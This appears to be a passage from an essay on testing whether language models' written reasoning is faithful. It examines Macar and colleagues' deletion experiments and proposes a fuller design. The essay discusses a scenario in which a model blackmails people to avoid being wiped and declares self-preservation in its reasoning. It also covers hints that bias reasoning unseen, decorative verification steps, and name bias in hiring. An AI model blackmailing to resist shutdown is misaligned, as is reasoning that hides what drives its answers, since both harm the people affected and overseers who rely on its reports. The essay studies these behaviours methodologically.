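Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations of self-preservation were mostly rationalizations. But a motive might influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. Deleting every sentence about survival from the reasoning leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model can still use the four emails about the wipe as it writes each new word. The declarations and the emails are then redundant cues. The experiment shows that the model hardly needed the declarations once it had read about the wipe, but not that the wipe didn't matter.

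Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation, because they studied only text and the model's internal states may differ from what it writes. But they say there is reason to take the result seriously, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word, so in a complicated situation it may have to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. They also inserted sentences about self-preservation, which had little effect. They argue that if the motive were important, directing the model's attention to it should have changed its behaviour.

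The first argument works better for plans than for motives. Working out whom to email and what to threaten takes several steps, but a tendency to resist being shut down might need none, because it could make some plans more likely than others. The second argument has the same weakness as the deletions, since the prompt already contained the threat to the model when the researchers inserted the sentences. If the motive is already having its full effect, stating it again may add nothing.

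Researchers would learn more by removing the wipe and the sentences about survival from the scenario, both separately and together.

| Wipe in the prompt | Survival in the reasoning | What blackmail would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | nothing about which cue matters |
| yes | no | the declaration isn't necessary |
| no | yes | the wipe isn't necessary |
| no | no | something else is enough |

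If blackmail became rare only in the last row, either the prompt or the written motive would be enough to keep it common. Even then, the model might be reacting to the wipe for some reason other than a desire to survive. It could be objecting to the loss of its work, or imitating stories about machines that resist being switched off. Removing the wipe would remove the trigger for all three, so it could not show which explanation is right.

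### Hints that outlast their removal

A cue in the prompt can also affect the model's reasoning, which can then carry the cue's influence after the cue itself is removed. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

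They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of this reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the reasoning, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

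Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases accumulate. Once the model has written most of its reasoning, the hint and the reasoning both favour B. A tester who then deletes the hint but keeps the reasoning will see little change, and may wrongly conclude that the hint had no influence. Zhou and colleagues' test, described earlier, avoids this mistake by removing the suggestion and sampling the whole response again.

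The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers selected reasoning that had reached the hinted answer. Reasoning that ends in B will probably favour B when transplanted, even if it went wrong by chance rather than because of the hint. Transplanting reasoning that reached B without a hint would show how much of the effect is specific to hints. The 40 questions are also unusual, since a model's response stays the same despite a hint more than 80% of the time.

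### Testing each step twice

Some researchers now test reasoning steps for both necessity and sufficiency. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose a "true thinking score" for each step of a model's reasoning on mathematics problems. They change a step by slightly altering its numbers, then stop the model right after that step and ask for its answer. They do this in two settings:

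- With the earlier steps intact, the loss of confidence in the original answer measures how necessary the step is.
- With the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, the gain from keeping the step correct measures how sufficient it is.

The score is the average size of the two effects. If a step repeats what an earlier one established, altering it makes no difference in the first setting, but the step can still restore the answer in the second. Under a perfect OR rule the two effects are 0 and 1, so the step scores 0.5, whereas a test of necessity alone would score it 0.

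Even so, many steps scored close to zero. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Some appeared to check earlier work. In one example, the reasoning contained a correct verification, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it and asked for an answer, the model answered wrongly despite the verification. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which is good evidence that the model did not need those steps as a group.

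Two settings still can't cover every combination of intact and altered steps. Suppose the three sentences about Ana's birthplace were successive steps of reasoning, where A states the country and B and C establish it only together. With A and B intact, C changes nothing, because A already gives the answer. With A and B both altered, C can't give the answer alone. C therefore scores zero, and so does B, although the model would use both if only A were missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal route. Stopping the model right after a step can also miss work that becomes useful only later.

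*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) partly addresses this last problem. It defines sufficiency for a whole chain of reasoning and necessity for a single step. Its test of necessity corrupts a step and lets the later steps adapt, so the effect of a preparatory step can appear later in the chain. But the later steps can also correct the error, making a step the model normally uses appear unnecessary, just as a deleted plan appears unnecessary when the model writes it again.

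### Removing a name from a job application

Employers sometimes hide applicants' names to prevent discrimination, and testers can do the same to find out whether a model's decisions depend on gender or ethnicity. But a résumé usually contains other signs of group membership, such as a women's college, a first language or a home address. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described such signs as redundant encodings in 2012. If a model can infer that an applicant is a woman from either her name or her college, removing the name may not change the model's decision, even if it would treat a man with the same qualifications differently.

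Suppose an application carries a woman's name and mentions captaining a women's chess team. A tester could change the name to a man's, the team to a men's team, or both. Changing only one creates an odd application, such as one from a man who captained a women's team, and the model might react to the oddity. Replacing the team is better than deleting it, because deleting it would also remove evidence of leadership. Not every cue can be replaced so cleanly. Fluency in Spanish, for example, may suggest an applicant's ethnicity, but it is also a qualification.

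Varying the name while keeping everything else fixed answers a different question. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, asking it to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé appeared with four names, typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers grouped similar sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified lowered the chance, for example, and sentences mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual in English and Spanish, often did too.

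The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but the name affected which sentences it wrote. The difference between Black women and white men in how often each kind of sentence appeared correlated weakly with that kind's effect on the decision (r = 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it suggests that a name, like the professor's hint, acts largely through the reasoning that follows it. If so, hiding the name after the model has written its reasoning would remove little of the name's effect.
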